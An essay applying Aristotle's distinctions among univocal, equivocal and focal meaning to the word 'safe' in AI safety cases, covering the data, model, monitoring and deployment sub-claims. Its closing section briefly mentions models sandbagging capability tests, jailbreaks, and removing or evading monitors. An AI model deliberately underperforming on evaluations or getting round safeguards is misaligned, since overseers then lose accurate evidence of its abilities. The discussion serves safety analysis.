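# Whether "safe" means the same thing across the parts of an AI safety case

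## Safety cases and the question about the word "safe"

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, military aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. The practice began in the United Kingdom. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the nuclear industry adopted it in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Over time, regulators moved from prescribing how to build and run a plant to setting goals, and left the developer or operator, who knew the system best, to show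 that it met them.

Since 2024, researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. The method's record in older industries is open to dispute. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt it on face validity, without conclusive evidence that it works. They also concede that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork, a danger exposed by the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

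People who write about AI safety cases speak of safe models, safe training data, safe monitoring and safe deployment contexts. The word "safe" may not mean the same thing in all four phrases, which matters a good deal because the conclusion of the safety case also uses it.

### Claims, argument and evidence

The definition of a safety case that engineers quote most often comes from a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56. The UK Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case* takes its wording from Issue 6 of that standard, which requires a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a convincing, understandable and sound case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The quoted phrase limits the claim to a particular use and setting, so a case that a machine is safe for trained staff in one factory does not support a claim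 that it is safe in a school workshop. Issue 8, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), keeps nearly the same wording and defines a "system" as something that can include personnel, procedures and data as well as equipment.

Every safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the brakes stop the train within 800 metres". Evidence is anything that bears on whether a claim is true, such as test results, inspection reports and analyses of how parts fail. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, through intermediate claims, to the overall claim. Projects sometimes produce many safety reports without explaining what the reports are supposed to demonstrate. Safety engineers call this problem "evidence without argument".

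Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, and the common format is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the rules. A rectangle, called a goal, holds a claim. A circle, called a solution, refers to an item of evidence. A parallelogram, called a strategy, may be placed between a goal and the goals beneath it to explain how the lower claims support the upper one. Other shapes record context, assumptions and justifications. Solid-headed arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to its context.

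The Club works through a safety case for a fictional factory press. The top goal is "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant". Two strategies support it: deal with every operating hazard the engineers have identified, and comply with every applicable standard and regulation. The first strategy produces one claim per hazard, for example that the hazard of an operator's hands getting trapped in the drive machinery is "sufficiently mitigated". The next claim down is that a cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. Below that are a claim that the design provides adequate protection and, finally, an inspection report.

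An author who draws two goals beneath a third is making the strong claim that the lower two, if true, are enough to establish the upper one. The diagram lets a reviewer find and challenge that claim, but it doesn't make the claim correct.

The Club also gives a simpler example of breaking up a claim, which it calls "divide and conquer". The top claim is "System is SAFE", and the claims below it are "Sub-system A is SAFE" and the same for sub-systems B and C. In the argument about the press, claims about particular hazards and regulations replace the word "safe" after one step. In the simpler example, the word appears again in all three lower claims, and the reader has to know what it means for a sub-system. The Club permits authors to leave "safe" undefined in a top goal on the grounds that the argument underneath spells out its meaning. That works well for the press, but less well when the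 claims underneath use the same undefined word, since their meaning then has to be spelled out too.

The Club warns that a term may also be "subtly redefined" from one level of an argument to the next. In its example, an author makes a claim about a system's software but supports it only with claims about the application software, so the argument doesn't cover the operating system. The meaning of "safe" could shift in the same way.

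### Safety as freedom from intolerable risk

What the top claim asserts depends on what safety is. A widely used definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers know as Guide 51. ISO and IEC are the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and they wrote the guide for committees that draft standards for products and systems of all kinds. Clause 3 reaches safety by way of four other terms:

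- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm.
- Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.
- Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, on the current values of society.
- Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

For the press, the moving drive machinery is a hazard and a crushed hand is a harm. The risk depends on how bad the injury would be and how probable it is. That probability depends on how often hands come near the machinery, how often something then goes wrong, and whether the operator can pull away in time. The cage lowers the probability, but not to zero, because someone can take the cage off.

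Guide 51 defines safety in clause 3 as freedom from intolerable risk. Some risk always remains, so a press that is safe in this sense may still injure somebody. The guide treats the popular idea that "safe" means protected from all hazards as a misunderstanding, and it advises standards writers to avoid the word where they can. Its own use of the word is not fully consistent, though. Clause 4 describes "safe" as the state of being protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. A product with a grave hazard that nobody has noticed could meet that description and fail the definition in clause 3.

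Calling a risk "tolerable" requires a judgement that no measurement can supply. Engineers can estimate probability and severity, but how much risk to tolerate depends on a society's values, what the product has to do, cost, and how close to absolute safety it is possible to get. ISO/IEC expect the tolerable level to change as technology improves. Under the British defence standard, only certain office-holders, called "accountable persons", can judge whether a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

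That standard, from the Ministry of Defence, also defines harm differently, as adverse impact on people, so damage to equipment counts only if someone is hurt. It defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of *harm*, whereas the ISO/IEC definition refers to risk. The two bodies therefore apply slightly different tests even when judging a complete machine rather than its parts.

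### An example system and its four claims

Suppose that a company runs an online assistant that answers questions. The system is invented, but its make-up is ordinary. The developer filtered the training data to take out dangerous material such as instructions for making weapons, and then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A separate monitor reads each answer before the user sees it and can block it. Terms of use limit who may use the assistant. A safety case on the "divide and conquer" pattern would have this top claim and these four sub-claims:

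- The assistant is acceptably safe for answering questions from its permitted users on the company's website.
  - The training data are safe.
  - The model is safe.
  - The monitoring is safe.
  - The deployment context is safe.

A careful author would write longer sentences, but short ones show the word "safe" on its own. One way to find out what it contributes to each sentence is to ask what would make that sentence false.

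The claim about the data is false if the filter missed something it should have removed, such as usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Those instructions have not hurt anyone yet, and they can do so through the assistant only after a model has learned from them and a user has extracted that knowledge.

The claim about the model is false if the model complies with requests it should refuse, perhaps after a user has reworded them. A tester could discover this without reading any training documents.

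The monitor never speaks to a user, so it cannot give dangerous answers itself. The claim about monitoring is false if the monitor misses dangerous answers, or if it detects them but no intervention follows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the second point in general terms, stating that monitoring primarily supports detection and escalation, and that its effectiveness depends on whether its signals reliably lead to timely intervention, such as human review or restricted access.

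The claim about the deployment context is false if the wrong people are using the assistant, for instance because the company never checks who signs up, or if permitted users have begun to rely on it for decisions the company did not foresee. Either can happen while all the software works as its designers intended.

These failures are of different kinds. The first is in the contents of a body of text, the second in how a model tends to respond, the third in what a detector misses or what happens after it catches something, and the fourth in facts about people and their circumstances. None of them is the same as the failure of the top claim, which is false if using the assistant carries an intolerable risk of harm. A sub-claim can be false while the top claim is true. For example, the training data may contain a dangerous document even though the model never reproduces anything from it. Yet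 an author who places the four goals beneath the top goal is claiming that together they are enough to establish it.

### Three possible answers

Philosophers have terms for the ways one word can apply to several things. A word is univocal when it applies to them all in the same sense, as "heavy" does to a stone and a suitcase. It is equivocal when it applies to them in different senses, as "bank" does to a lender and the side of a river. It has focal meaning when its other senses are defined by their relation to one primary sense. For example, a diet is healthy because it keeps a body healthy, and a complexion is healthy because it is a sign of a healthy body.

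If "safe" is univocal across the four sub-claims, an auditor can apply a single definition to the data, the model, the monitoring and the context. If the word is equivocal, the inference from the sub-claims to the top claim risks the fallacy of equivocation, in which an argument seems valid only because a word changes its sense between premises. If the word has a focal meaning, its primary sense might belong to the whole system in use, and the author would need to explain to the auditor how each component affects that system's risk. There are tests for telling the three apart, and applying them requires examining each component more closely.

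Little published work frames the question in exactly these terms, though safety engineers at York have come close. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. He also calls safety a context-sensitive property of the whole system. Taken strictly, this seems to mean that a data set or a model has no safety of its own. Yet Habli and colleagues set out separate "safety arguments" for the AI system, for a model trained for a specific purpose (where the choice of data sets is a main concern) and for a general-purpose model. A central open question, they say, is how the whole argument fits together. They also observe that the emerging work on frontier AI argues about a model's capabilities in isolation from any specific deployment environment. Such an argument omits the environment, one of the two things the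 defence definition requires.

Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case into components, such as the "pretraining safety case" other researchers had proposed for the stage at which a model learns from its main body of data. They argue that the steps of development are too closely interrelated for this, and that the strength of a safety case lies in evaluating the system as a whole. The top goal in their own GSN example, "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", does not use the disputed word "safe".

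Writers on AI policy have tended to settle the question by stipulating a definition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "the system is safe enough" interchangeably with "the system does not pose unacceptable risk". This definition is close to Guide 51's, but it applies to systems and does not cover what a safe data set would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* likewise treats the model as one component of a larger system, in which the monitoring, controls and guardrails around the model enforce safety.

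## One sense, unrelated senses, and senses tied to a common end

Aristotle asked in the fourth century BC how one word can apply to things of different kinds, and philosophers still rely on his distinctions.

### Three ways to share a name

In the first chapter of the *Categories*, Aristotle contrasts things that share a name and a definition with things that share only a name. Ward's *Aristotle on Homonymy* explains the contrast with Aristotle's examples. A human being and an ox are both animals, and what it is to be an animal is the same for each. The Greek word for "animal" also covered painted figures, so a human being and a drawing of one could share that name, but the drawing isn't an animal in the way the human being is. Aristotle called the human and the ox "synonymous", and the human and the drawing "homonymous". Modern grammarians use these terms for words rather than things, so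 the later terms "univocal" and "equivocal" are less confusing.

Aristotle describes a third case in the second chapter of *Metaphysics*, book Gamma, where he compares the word "being" with "healthy". Things can be healthy in several ways, but always with reference to health. Comay del Junco (2022), in *Aristotle on Comparison*, illustrates the four relations on his list:

- Kale is healthy because it preserves health.
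- Exercise is healthy because it produces health.
- A clear complexion is healthy because it is a sign of health.
- A body is healthy because it is capable of having health.

Comay del Junco draws two conditions from the example for calling two things by the same word, here "healthy", with reference to a central item, here health. First, the definition of the word as applied to each thing must contain the definition of the central item plus some further information, such as "produces" or "is a sign of". Nobody can explain what a healthy diet is, for instance, without mentioning health. Second, the definition of the central item must not contain the definition of the word as applied to either thing, so a doctor can explain what health is without mentioning diets.

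The central item in this example is health itself, not a healthy thing. Tolkiehn (2020) points out in *The Notions of Homonymy, Synonymy, Multivocity, and Pros Hen in Aristotle* that Aristotle's examples differ in this respect. With friendship, the central item is one kind of friendship, the kind based on virtue, and friendships based on usefulness or pleasure get the name by their relation to it. "Safe" looks more like "healthy". The central item would be safety as Guide 51 defines it, freedom from intolerable risk. The online assistant in use would correspond to the body, which can have health or lack it. The training data, the model, the monitor and the deployment context would correspond to diet, exercise and the other things that affect a body's health.

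Scholars disagree about whether words like "healthy" are a special kind of equivocal, or homonymous, word or a class of their own. Aristotle treats "healthy" as ambiguous in the *Topics*, his handbook for debaters, but in the *Metaphysics* he denies that such words are homonymous. G. E. L. Owen, whose 1960 paper began the modern debate, thought Aristotle had changed his mind. Comay del Junco favours a separate class, while Shields (1999), in *Order in multiplicity*, counts these words as homonymous but connected. For a safety case, the label matters less than the fact that showing "safe" has more than one sense would not show that its senses are unrelated.

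### What connects the senses

Owen coined the term "focal meaning" for the third case, and many later scholars regret his choice. Cameron (2014), in *Is Ground Said-in-Many-Ways?*, calls it misleading because it suggests that only the meanings of words matter. Ward reports that Owen meant it chiefly as a claim about language. Aristotle's point was mainly about things, such as the fact that exercise produces health whatever people call it.

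If focal meaning depends on how things are related, and not only on language, an author can't connect "safe data" to "safe system" just by writing a suitable glossary entry. The data must affect what happens when people use the assistant, and the author needs evidence that they do.

Owen also proposed that statements about the dependent things can be translated into statements about the central one. Tolkiehn objects that this is too broad. Statements about snow can be translated into statements about water, and statements about people into statements about animals, yet "animal" applies to people and oxen in the same sense.

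Shields looked for a tighter condition than that things with the same name all relate to a single source, because everything is related to everything else somehow. He shows the problem with an artificial definition of a financial bank as a business that handles money and is within several hundred miles of a river bank. This definition mentions river banks, and a river bank can be defined without mentioning finance, so even "bank", the textbook example of an equivocal word, would meet the looser condition. Similarly, lawyers may call a data set "safe" because the company holds a licence for every document in it. The licence has some connection with the assistant but no bearing on whether the assistant helps someone make a nerve agent.

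To exclude such cases, Shields requires a causal connection. Ward notes that he took this idea from Cajetan, a Renaissance commentator on Thomas Aquinas. Aristotle recognised four kinds of cause: what a thing is made of, its form, what brings it about, and what it is for. A thing that shares the name is a case of what Shields calls core-dependent homonymy only if it stands in one of these four relations to the central case. Exercise is "healthy" because it brings health about, and a scalpel is "medical" because of what it is for. A "healthy salary" has none of these relations to health, so it is excluded. Shields's last condition is that the central case must be responsible for the existence of the others, not the other way round.

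Tolkiehn accepts that the causal account works for exercise and scalpels but doubts that it is Aristotle's. It is hard to say which of the four causes connects a complexion with the health it indicates, or kale with the health it preserves. Tolkiehn's objection to the last condition matters more for "safe". Aristotle remarks that health exists when a person is healthy, which hardly suggests that health exists first and then makes people healthy. According to Tolkiehn, the central item needs to come first only in definition.

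The safety of the online assistant fits Tolkiehn's version better. If anything, the filter, the refusals and the monitor bring about the system's safety, which neither exists before them nor causes them. This would count against treating the system's safety as central under Shields's last condition, but not under Tolkiehn's, because defining a safe component may require mentioning the system's safety even though the system is safe only because of its components. Shields's requirement of a real connection, causal in most cases, between each component and the risk to people is still worth keeping for a safety case.

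### Testing the word on the four components

In *Topics* I.15, Aristotle gives more than a dozen tests for whether a word has one sense or several. As Cameron observes, they can reveal several senses but don't show how those senses are organised. The tests can therefore count against the view that "safe" has one sense, but they can't determine whether its senses are unrelated or connected by a focal meaning.

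The most direct method is to compare definitions. Aristotle takes two phrases containing the same word, defines each, and then removes the nouns to see whether the same thing is left. In Greek one word covered a white body and a clear note. A white body is a body of a certain colour and a clear note is a note that is easy to hear, so once "body" and "note" are gone the remainders differ. The same can be done with the example system:

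- Safe training data are data without usable instructions for causing serious harm.
- A safe model is a model that refuses dangerous requests, even after a user rewords them.
- Safe monitoring is monitoring that catches dangerous answers and gets them blocked.
- A safe deployment context is a setting in which permitted people use the assistant for purposes the company foresaw.

If we remove the nouns from these definitions, four different conditions remain, so "safe" as defined here has more than one sense. Someone could answer that the definitions are too specific, and that a broader one, such as "contributes to the safety of the system", covers all four. Aristotle anticipated this answer. He imagines someone who defines both what produces health and what indicates it as "related commensurably to health", and he replies that we must then ask what "commensurably" means in each case. For what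 produces health, it may mean "in the right amount to produce health", and for what indicates health, "such as to show what state the body is in". The ambiguity would then be in the definition, where it is harder to notice.

Another way to tell whether a word has more than one sense is to look at its opposites. The opposite of a sharp note is a flat one and the opposite of a sharp blade is a dull one, so "sharp" has at least two senses. An unsafe model gives people dangerous help, while an unsafe monitor fails to notice that help before it reaches them. "Dangerous" works well enough as the opposite of "safe" for the model, the data and the setting, but a "dangerous monitor" sounds like one that injures people. The natural words for a monitor that misses things are "unreliable" and "ineffective".

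This result suggests that the monitor differs from the other three, but it isn't decisive. When a word describes how well things serve a purpose, it can keep one sense even though the things fail in different ways. For example, a useless knife is blunt and a useless umbrella leaks, but few people would conclude that "useful" has a different meaning for each.

Aristotle also recommends checking whether a term's plain negation has more than one sense. "Failing to see" can mean lacking the power of sight or not using it at the moment, so "seeing" has two senses as well. "The monitoring is not safe" is ambiguous in the same way, even though it describes a single component. The monitor may be unable to recognise dangerous answers, or it may have that ability but be switched off.

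His advice to check adverbs reveals another sense. A model that answers safely avoids harming people. Data that a company stores safely are protected from theft and fire, so here the data are what could be harmed. A "safe data set" can therefore mean one that is harmless or one that is well guarded, and a data set can easily be either without being the other.

Aristotle held that when a word applies to two things in the same sense, it applies to one more than the other or to both equally. Cameron's example of a comparison that fails is that a professor can't be sharper than a knife, because "sharp" has a different sense for each. It is similarly baffling to ask whether the monitor is safer than the data, though we easily understand that one model is safer than another, or that one monitor is safer than another in the sense of missing less. Comparisons of safety make sense within each kind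 of component but not between kinds, as we would expect if "safe" had a different sense for each.

This test has two difficulties. First, a comparison may sound odd because there is no shared measure, not because the word changes sense. Asking whether ladders are safer than mushrooms is also strange, but "safe" could mean the same in both cases, and a statistician could compare them by counting injuries per use. Second, Shields and Comay del Junco disagree about what a successful comparison proves. Shields reads Aristotle as holding that things can be compared only if the word applies to them in the same sense. Comay del Junco answers that Aristotle says only that equivocal things can't be compared, which leaves open whether things can be compared when the word applies to them in connected senses.

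Part of their dispute is about a line of Aristotle's *Physics* that survives in two versions. In one version, whatever is not univocal is incomparable, and in the other, whatever is not equivocal is comparable. Comay del Junco prefers the second and supports it with a passage from the *Protrepticus*, an early work that survives only in fragments. There Aristotle states that health is "more good" than healthy things, although "good" does not have the same account for both. Shields objects that the example switches from "healthy" to "good", and that "good" may apply to both in one sense. Comay del Junco replies that it doesn't, since health is good in itself and healthy things are good because of what they produce.

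For "safe", this means that a failed comparison is better evidence than a successful one. An engineer might make sense of the question about the monitor and the data by asking which does more to lower the risk of the whole assistant. If Comay del Junco is right, succeeding in that comparison would not show that "safe" has one sense, because things described by a word with a focal meaning can sometimes be ranked too.

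Linguists often test whether a word has separate senses by applying it once to two things and checking whether the result sounds like a pun. "The bank lends to farmers and floods every spring" does, because "bank" would need two unrelated senses at once. "The training data, the model and the monitoring are all safe" is vague but sounds normal, which counts against the view that the senses of "safe" are as unrelated as those of "bank". This doesn't show that "safe" has a single sense, because "Her diet and her complexion are both healthy" sounds nearly as normal, even though "healthy" has two senses there, related through a focal meaning.

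John Duns Scotus, writing around 1300, counted a concept as univocal if affirming and denying it of the same thing is a contradiction, and if it can serve as the middle term of a syllogism. The middle term appears in both premises and links them, as "human" does in "All humans are mortal, Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal". An equivocal word breaks the link, as "healthy" does in "Whatever is healthy can fall ill, her diet is healthy, so her diet can fall ill".

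On the contradiction part of the criterion, "safe" has at least two senses even for the data alone. Data under lock and key that contain a recipe for a nerve agent are both safe and not safe, and there is no contradiction in saying so. The syllogism can be tried with "safe" as its middle term:

1. Whatever is safe exposes nobody to an intolerable risk when people put it to its intended use.
2. The filtered training data are safe.
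3. Therefore the filtered training data expose nobody to an intolerable risk when people put them to their intended use.

The first premise is true of systems under the Guide 51 definition. The second can be true in the sense that the filter removed everything it should have. The conclusion may still be false, because the intended use of the data is to train the assistant, and an assistant with no knowledge of weapons could confidently give users badly wrong advice about doses of medicine. If both premises are true and the conclusion is false, "safe" must have changed its sense between the two premises.

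Someone who holds that "safe" has one sense throughout can reject the second premise and say that a thorough filter isn't enough to make the data safe. The syllogism therefore shows that a filtering team's ordinary sense of "safe" differs from the sense in the definition of a safe system, but not that a single sense couldn't be defined for both. Cajetan disputed the criterion itself for words that apply by proportion, such as "seeing", which applies to the eye and, by comparison, to the mind. He held that such a word can be a middle term without being strictly univocal. His defence would not extend easily to "healthy" or "safe", whose senses are connected differently.

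### Evidence from linguistics

Linguists have studied "safe" and "risk" outside safety cases, and their findings help explain the mixed results. Fauconnier and Turner (2002), in *Conceptual Blending and the Mind's Hidden Complexities*, compare three sentences: "The child is safe", "The beach is safe" and "The shovel is safe". They argue that "safe" leads the hearer to imagine a danger suited to the noun and the occasion, rather than assigning one property to all three things. The child might be in danger from the shovel or the sea, and the shovel might be in danger of getting broken.

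Compound words show the same flexibility. Fauconnier and Turner (2003) point out in *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* that "dolphin-safe" on a can of tuna means that the fishing crew took measures to avoid harming dolphins. "Shark-safe" swimming is swimming with little danger of shark attack. "Child-safe" rooms are free of the usual dangers to children. The dolphin and the child are possible victims, and the shark is a possible attacker. English grammar doesn't mark this difference, so the reader has to know about tuna nets and sharks to understand the words.

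Fauconnier and Turner think a reader interprets "safe" by combining the actual situation, say a swimmer in a bay, with a general scenario of danger to imagine a shark attacking the swimmer. The reader then notices that the actual situation differs from the imagined one, and "safe" expresses that difference.

The dolphin in "dolphin-safe" can have several roles. "Dolphin-safe diving" could describe human divers whom dolphins protect, at no risk to the dolphins, or a way of diving that imitates dolphins. Fauconnier and Turner also suggest "dolphin-safe goldfish", in which dolphins would be the predators. A "safe dolphin" could be a protected dolphin or one that won't hurt anybody.

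Charles Fillmore and Sue Atkins found comparable variety in the word "risk". Knowles's *The riskiness of Risk* reports that they worked from about 1,770 examples found in a 25-million-word corpus. Their approach, frame semantics, describes a word through the typical situation, or "frame", that people must know about to understand it. In a summary quoted in Kjellmer's *Polysemous 'risk'*, they explain that the lexicographer sets out the frame and its categories, then describes how the associated concepts enter into a particular use. The frame for "risk" includes a person, something the person values, and a mishap that might damage it. People can therefore risk their savings (the valued thing), risk bankruptcy (the mishap) or risk a bet (the act that may lead to the mishap).

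When the online assistant is involved in a dangerous scenario, the model is a possible source of harm, the training data are an indirect source, and the monitor protects against harm. The deployment context is the set of circumstances, including the people who might do harm and the people who might suffer it. The data and the model can also be at risk of theft. If an author calls all four components safe, the reader has to work out which role each one has.

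This evidence supports part of each side's case. All the uses of "safe" draw on the same general scenario, which explains why they don't feel like unrelated senses, but the roles vary, and so the opposites and comparisons go wrong. Fauconnier and Turner's "red pencil" example shows how hard it is to settle whether a change of role is also a change of sense. The phrase can mean a pencil painted red, one that writes in red, or one used to record the activities of a team in red. They hold that people interpret "red pencil" by the same mental operations as "dolphin-safe", yet it would be strange to conclude that "red" has a separate sense for each kind of pencil. Their evidence also consists of well-chosen examples, not experiments on how people read safety documents.

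### The case for a single sense

A defender of one sense can make use of the linguistic evidence by treating the scenario as part of the definition. The argument has four steps:

1. A claim that something is safe is incomplete until it is clear what is safe, for whom, against which harms and under which conditions.
2. Once complete, every such claim has the same form: under conditions C, the thing X does not expose the people P to an intolerable risk of the harms H.
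3. The four sub-claims about the assistant can fail in different ways only because X, P, H and C differ.
4. Therefore "safe" stands for a single relation and has a single sense.

The first step is very plausible. It fits the defence definition, which requires a given application and environment, and other common words behave the same way. A town can be far from the sea and a planet far from its star, and "far" stands for the same relation in both cases, although the distances and the objects have little in common. The third step explains the awkward results about opposites and comparisons without assuming several senses.

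The second step fails for the monitor. A monitor that is switched off does nothing, so it exposes nobody to risk and meets the definition. Yet an author who claims that the assistant's monitoring is safe surely means to rule out such a monitor. The definition suits things that might cause harm, such as models and ladders, but something meant to protect people has to do more than avoid causing harm. "The child is safe" doesn't fit the form either, since the child is one of the people P and not the thing X.

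The defender can reply that switching off the monitor does raise the risk of the whole assistant, and can define a component as safe if it does not push the system's risk above the tolerable level. The useless monitor then correctly counts as unsafe, because it lets the risk rise. The same definition applies to the data, the model and the deployment context, however each affects the risk, so "safe" would have one sense across all four components.

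However, if "push" is read in the natural way, every component of an unsafe assistant can count as safe. On that reading, a component pushes the risk too high if the risk is intolerable but would be tolerable with a better component in its place. Suppose the model complies with 10 per cent of dangerous requests, the monitor misses half of the resulting answers, and the tolerable level is one dangerous answer getting through per 100 dangerous requests. Five get through. With a better model, which complies with 4 per cent, two would get through. Two would also get through with the old model and a better monitor, which misses only a fifth. Neither replacement alone makes the risk tolerable, so both components count as safe, even though five times the tolerable number of dangerous answers get through. With both replacements, fewer than one per 100 requests would get through.

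The company can repair the definition by dividing the tolerable risk among the components in advance. It could, for instance, allow the model to comply with at most 4 per cent of dangerous requests and the monitor to miss at most a fifth of dangerous answers. A component is then safe if it stays within its limit, where the limits together keep the risk of the whole system tolerable. This is the most defensible single definition, and it gives the right answer in the example because both of the original components exceed their limits.

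### Whether the single definition is really a focal one

An opponent can object that this definition restates the focal view. "Tolerable risk of the whole system" is the Guide 51 definition of a safe system, so the definition of a safe component contains the definition of the system's safety plus further information about limits. Guide 51 defines the system's safety without mentioning components. The definition therefore meets both of Comay del Junco's conditions and includes the primary, system-level sense that the defender set out to avoid.

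The defender can reasonably reply that a univocal definition may contain a relation. "Nutritious" means roughly "nourishing to a body that consumes it". This definition mentions a body, and bodies are defined without reference to food, but bread and milk are nutritious in exactly the same sense. "Healthy" is different because the relation to health changes from case to case. Exercise produces health, and a complexion is a sign of it. If the data, the model, the monitor and the context all have the same relation to the system, then "safe" resembles "nutritious" and has the same sense for each component, even though its definition refers to the system.

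The defender's reply succeeds only in part, because it gives "safe" one sense for components and another for the system. A safe component stays within its share of the tolerable risk, while a safe system is free from intolerable risk. In the "divide and conquer" argument, "safe" would then have the same sense in all four sub-claims but a different, though related, sense in the top claim. This change of meaning between the premises and the conclusion can damage the argument.

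The further information may also differ across the four cases. "Stays within its limit" may be like Aristotle's "commensurably", a single phrase for several relations. An auditor needs a different test for each limit. The limit on the model is a rate of compliance, and the limit on the monitor is a rate of missed answers. A limit on the data might be the number of usable weapons instructions left after filtering, and a limit on the context might be the share of users whose identity the company has failed to check.

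Philosophers have had a similar argument about "grounding", the relation between a fact and whatever makes it the case. A ball is red because it is maroon, and an act may be wrong because it is a lie. Cameron reports that Kathrin Koslicki distinguishes three possibilities: grounding could be one relation, a family of distinct relations of one general kind, or a set of relations that share the name but merely resemble one another. Koslicki doubts that it is one relation, because the connections in the two examples differ in strength. Maroon things are always red, but some people think that a lie to save a life isn't wrong. Jessica Wilson adds that the general term is no use in explanations, because philosophers always have to mention the specific relation to learn anything.

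Cameron suggests a focal account, which keeps some unity among the relations without treating them all as the same. The middle possibility on Koslicki's list might also describe "safe" under the single definition, with staying within a limit as the general kind and staying within each of the four specific limits as its varieties. "Safe" would then have one sense, just as "animal" has one sense when applied to a human being and an ox. Wilson's complaint would still apply, because someone who learns that the training data stay within their limit learns almost nothing until they know what is limited and why the limit was worth setting.

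The single definition therefore seems best understood as a coherent proposal for how authors might use the word, but it poorly describes what they are likely to mean already. A team that calls its data "safe" because the filter caught the weapons instructions hasn't divided up the risk of any system, and may not know which system will use the data. The focal view describes uses like these more accurately because it lets each component have its own definition and requires only that each definition relate to the safety of a system in use.

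### The focal reading of the components

On the focal view, each sub-claim about the assistant needs a definition that names a specific contribution to the safety of the whole. Some of these contributions resemble the relations in Aristotle's health example more closely than others.

| Component | What "safe" means on the focal reading | Nearest relation in the health example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | They help to produce a model that cannot easily give users the means of serious harm | Producing health, as exercise does |
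| Model | Its refusals keep dangerous help from reaching users in the first place | Producing health |
| Monitoring | It catches dangerous answers that the model gives anyway, and gets them blocked | Preserving health, as kale does |
| Deployment context | It keeps the users and their purposes within the range in which the other safeguards work | None exactly; perhaps the climate in which a body stays well |

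The match with Aristotle's list is inexact in places. The model could also count as preserving safety, since it keeps refusing for as long as people use it. The list also has no obvious place for surroundings, and Shields's four causes don't help much, because a list of permitted users is a condition under which other things work and hardly a cause itself. This is not a serious problem on Tolkiehn's view, which requires the definition of a safe context to mention the safety of the system but doesn't require the relation between them to be on any fixed list.

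The table leaves out being a sign of health because none of the four components is primarily a sign of safety. Evidence is such a sign, and when engineers describe a test result as "safe", they usually mean that it indicates a safe system, as a clear complexion indicates a healthy body. Monitoring is partly a sign of safety too. If a monitor has blocked very little for months, the model may seldom give dangerous answers, or the monitor may be missing them. A reader who doesn't know which sense of "safe monitoring" the author meant could mistake one case for the other.

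AI systems differ from one another much more than human bodies do, which also limits the comparison with health. People can call a diet healthy without saying whose body they have in mind, because bodies are similar enough that the same vegetables are good for most people, although a diet that suits an athlete may harm someone with kidney disease. The filtered data that help to make a cautious question-answering assistant safe might not help in a system that operates machinery, where the danger comes from wrong movements rather than harmful knowledge. On the focal reading, "the training data are safe" is therefore incomplete until the author names the system. Some writers go further and deny that a component can be safe at all.

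## What it means to call a model safe

Whether those writers are right depends partly on what people mean by a safe model. They may mean that the model cannot cause a certain harm, that it can but tends not to, or that safeguards around it prevent the harm. Suppose a user asks the online assistant for help making a nerve agent. The model might lack the chemistry knowledge to help, it might have the knowledge but refuse, or it might write instructions that the monitor then blocks. The user gets no useful help in any of these cases, so a quick trial of the finished assistant may not reveal which claim is true.

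The difference matters because each claim needs different evidence, and different changes can make it false.

| What "the model is safe" asserts | Evidence that would support it | Changes that could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the harm | Skilled testers fail to get the harmful behaviour out of it, even with good tools and extra training | Better prompts or tools, more computing power, fine-tuning |
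| The model can do the harm but is disposed not to | It refuses, or keeps to its instructions, in realistic tests and under pressure | Jailbreaks, fine-tuning, situations unlike the tests |
| Safeguards keep the model from doing the harm | Attacks on the model with its safeguards in place fail | Someone removes a safeguard, gets round it or steals the model's weights |

Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. The weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's monitor.

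Clymer and colleagues drew similar distinctions in an early proposal for AI safety cases in 2024. They called the three types of argument inability, trustworthiness and control, and added a fourth, deference, for when developers might rely on trusted AI advisers' judgement. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the later work, including *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which also used inability arguments, and a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities.

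### What a model cannot do

An inability claim has the advantage of not depending on the model's refusals or on anyone keeping a monitor running. But it is hard to establish, because testers can observe only that the model failed in their tests. The UK's AI Security Institute had several models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and varied how many tokens (small pieces of text) they could process. The models kept getting further as the limit rose, up to 100 million tokens for some of them. A model that fails with a small limit may therefore succeed with a larger one.

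In the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) address this problem. They ask developers of the most capable models to test with at least the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and with the tools it will have in use. Developers must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. These precautions make an inability claim more credible, but the claim still covers only the attackers and tools that the developer had in mind. It can also become outdated without warning because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a company that builds on another firm's model may not control, or even know about, that firm's updates.

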